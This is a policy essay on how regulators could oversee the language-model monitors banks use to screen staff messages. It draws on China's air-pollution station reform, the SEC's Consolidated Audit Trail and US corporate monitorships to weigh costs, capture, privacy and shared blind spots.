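Local officials in China used to collect air pollution readings and pass them on without any outside check. Between 2012 and 2014, before it outsourced its air stations, the government connected them to a system that sent the data to Beijing in real time and raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities and found that reported coarse dust rose by 35% as soon as a city's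 stations joined the system, and stayed higher.

The stations measured coarse dust with the same equipment as before, and satellite data showed no jump in the particles in the air, so the change was in the reporting. Reported levels rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 afterwards, so the earlier reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the effect city by city and found clear under-reporting in 33 of 74 cities, with worse under-reporting in poorer and more polluted ones. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis with different weather data and statistical choices and got much the same result.

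The reform combined live transmission, cross-checks between stations and the stricter rules on completeness, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The reform also led to a sharp rise in online searches for face masks and air filters. Axbard and Deng report in *Informed Enforcement* that central monitoring led local officials to take more action against polluting firms, which reduced pollution.

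But the cities still looked after the equipment. Officials sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, taking it out when the readings became suspiciously low. The ministry outsourced the stations in 2016 to stop this. A sales manager at a bank could do something similar by telling the team to discuss returns by phone. The regulator's monitor would then miss those conversations, even if it worked perfectly on everything it received.

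In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a US database of trades, from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Congress would pay for it, and comments are open until 25 January 2027 (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). Exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC or a body it appoints. The database doesn't monitor trading, but it gives regulators the raw data needed for a rerun. A broker would also find it hard to leave out a trade, because the exchange reports it too. Bank messages have no second report like this unless the mail and chat providers report them.

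The industry it monitors mostly welcomes the change. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from the main trade group for American securities firms, blames the present arrangement for insular decisions and cost overruns. SIFMA's members would also save money if taxpayers paid for the CAT.

### The five measures compared

The table treats each measure on its own, although a regulator could combine several.

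| Measure | What the firm still controls | Cost | Evidence | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign the vendor | Payment, settings, data, review of alerts | Little for the regulator | Long use for human reviewers, but no measured effect on strictness | The vendor tries to please the bank it bills |
| Pay from a levy | Choice of vendor, settings, data, review of alerts | The same total, shared across the industry | Gujarat and China, in both cases together with assignment | Other business between vendor and bank |
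| Fix the settings | Choice of vendor, payment, data, review of alerts | Moderate, more if each bank gets its own | China's completeness rules, which came with other changes | Settings go out of date or suit few banks |
| Rerun a sample | Everything, but the regulator can see the results | About 17 hours of reading per bank each month | Back-checks in Gujarat and satellites in China exposed false reports | Rare breaches and flaws in the monitor go unnoticed |
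| Operate the monitor | Its response to findings, and whatever its staff say on other channels | About ten reviewers per bank at the strict threshold | Reported pollution rose 35% in China | High cost, stolen data or political interference |

Reruns give the most information for the money. Together with assignment, a levy and a ban on other business, they would address most of the firm's power over the vendor without making officials read every alert. The objections to official control are strongest when the regulator runs the monitor itself.

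### Skill and money

A regulator may lack the staff to do this work. China's ministry handed its stations to private companies partly because it did not have enough specialists to run nearly 1,500 of them. Reviewing alerts at the strict threshold for fifty banks the size of the invented one would take about 500 people. Engineers who understand language models can also earn more elsewhere.

Rerunning 1% samples for the same fifty banks would take about 830 hours of reading a month, or five or six people's work, plus a few engineers to maintain the copies. The regulator could charge the banks for this, as the FCA does for its reviews. The cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail is only a limited warning, because the exchanges and FINRA ran it and it has to take in every order in the market. A regulator that starts with a sample can see whether the results justify spending more.

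Engineers are harder for a regulator to replace than readers. Without someone who can tell whether its copy of the monitor is the version the bank uses, the regulator would have to rely on the vendor's word. Remote attestation helps, but the regulator still needs someone who understands the result.

### Politics and capture

Officials have interests too, and a single decision about an official monitor would affect every firm at once. The Justice Department's use of corporate monitors shows how quickly policy can change. According to Winston Taylor, the department's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024 and one in 2025. Winston Taylor expects the number to stay very low under the Trump administration. The changes don't simply follow party lines, because the two years with none came under President Biden, whose administration had said it would use corporate monitors more.

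In April 2025 the US Justice Department paused corporate monitorships while it reviewed them, and companies were pressing it to end theirs, Reuters reported (Prentice and Lynch (2025), in *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say*). A judge had already let it end the monitorship at Glencore, a commodities company that agreed in 2022 to pay more than $1 billion over bribery and market manipulation. Those at NatWest and Stericycle also ended early, according to *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* by Guidepost Solutions, which sells monitoring services. Some of these companies may have improved enough to deserve this, but a monitor that the government can withdraw after lobbying offers weak protection.

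The problem extends beyond corporate monitors. *Canceled Corporate Enforcement* (2026), from Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, counts 53 cancelled or halted enforcement actions at the Justice Department, about a third of its total, and 30 at the SEC. Such a count includes weak cases that any administration might have dropped.

Leaving the monitor with the bank doesn't avoid capture, because the bank has a more direct interest in leniency than any official. A better response is to leave officials less to decide. A law could require a monthly rerun for every large bank, have a public random draw pick the messages, and oblige the regulator to publish the share of verdicts that matched the bank's log. A government that wanted to go easy on a bank, or to harass one, would then have to do so in public. Funding the regulator through a levy protects it from budget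 cuts but gives the industry a reason to sue. Money from Congress, as in the SEC's proposal, ends those lawsuits but makes the system depend on each year's budget.

### Surveillance and theft

The Consolidated Audit Trail alarmed even firms used to reporting their trades. Trade groups called it an "Orwellian" threat to investors' privacy, according to PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*. In January 2026 the SEC allowed the operators to stop collecting customers' names, addresses, years of birth and Social Security numbers, PolicyRisk reports. The SEC evidently thought it could supervise the market without a central file of customers' identities.

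Bank messages are more sensitive than trades, because customers may mention a divorce or an illness when they explain why they need money. Removing names helps less here, because the text itself often identifies the writer. If a regulator collected every message from fifty banks of this size, it would receive 50 million a month, and a thief could get them all by breaking into one place. The state could also search them for reasons unrelated to banking.

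A rerun greatly reduces this risk. The regulator would need half a million messages a month instead of 50 million and could delete them once it had settled any disputes. It could also run its copy of the monitor in an enclave at the mail provider and receive only the verdicts. Someone would then read only the messages on which the two verdicts differ. Some intrusion would remain, but the banks' own monitors already check all of these messages.

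### A shared blind spot

An official monitor that every bank had to use would repeat its mistakes at all of them, and criminals would need to study only one system.

Suppose the official monitor and the invented bank's own monitor each miss 200 of the 1,000 breaches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 40 of the same breaches. If they ran on the same model, both would miss the same 200, and the second check would find nothing new. Language models from different developers often share mistakes, so the real figure would lie between 40 and 200.

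The official monitor should therefore add to the banks' monitors, not replace them. A regulator could also run each sample through a second monitor from a different developer and have people read the messages that only one of them flags. To find breaches that both miss, the regulator would still need customers' complaints, whistleblowers and people who read some unflagged messages. These limits don't justify leaving the choice of monitor to the market, where banks may all buy the same product anyway.

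### When silence looks like permission

A bank whose messages all pass through an official monitor may conclude that whatever the monitor doesn't flag is allowed. A salesperson could write "you can count on 6%", see that the message isn't flagged, and use the phrase with every customer.

Good readings can lead officials to enforce the law less. After Chinese cities gave their station operators other contracts and the readings improved, local authorities took less action on air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station than against firms farther away, apparently because the good readings removed the pressure to enforce the law. In the United States, Galeotti's memo instructs prosecutors not to impose a corporate monitor if the company's main regulator can oversee it well enough. This avoids paying for the same work twice, but prosecutors then depend on the regulator to actually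 check the company.

A law can provide that the absence of an alert proves nothing and that the firm remains fully liable, as FINRA proposes for members that use AI to review their communications. This would work in court but would probably do less to protect a bank's compliance budget, because a finance director who knows that the regulator is checking every message will ask why the bank needs its own reviewers. A bank could rely much less on a 1% sample, since everyone would know that the regulator hadn't looked at the other 99% of messages.
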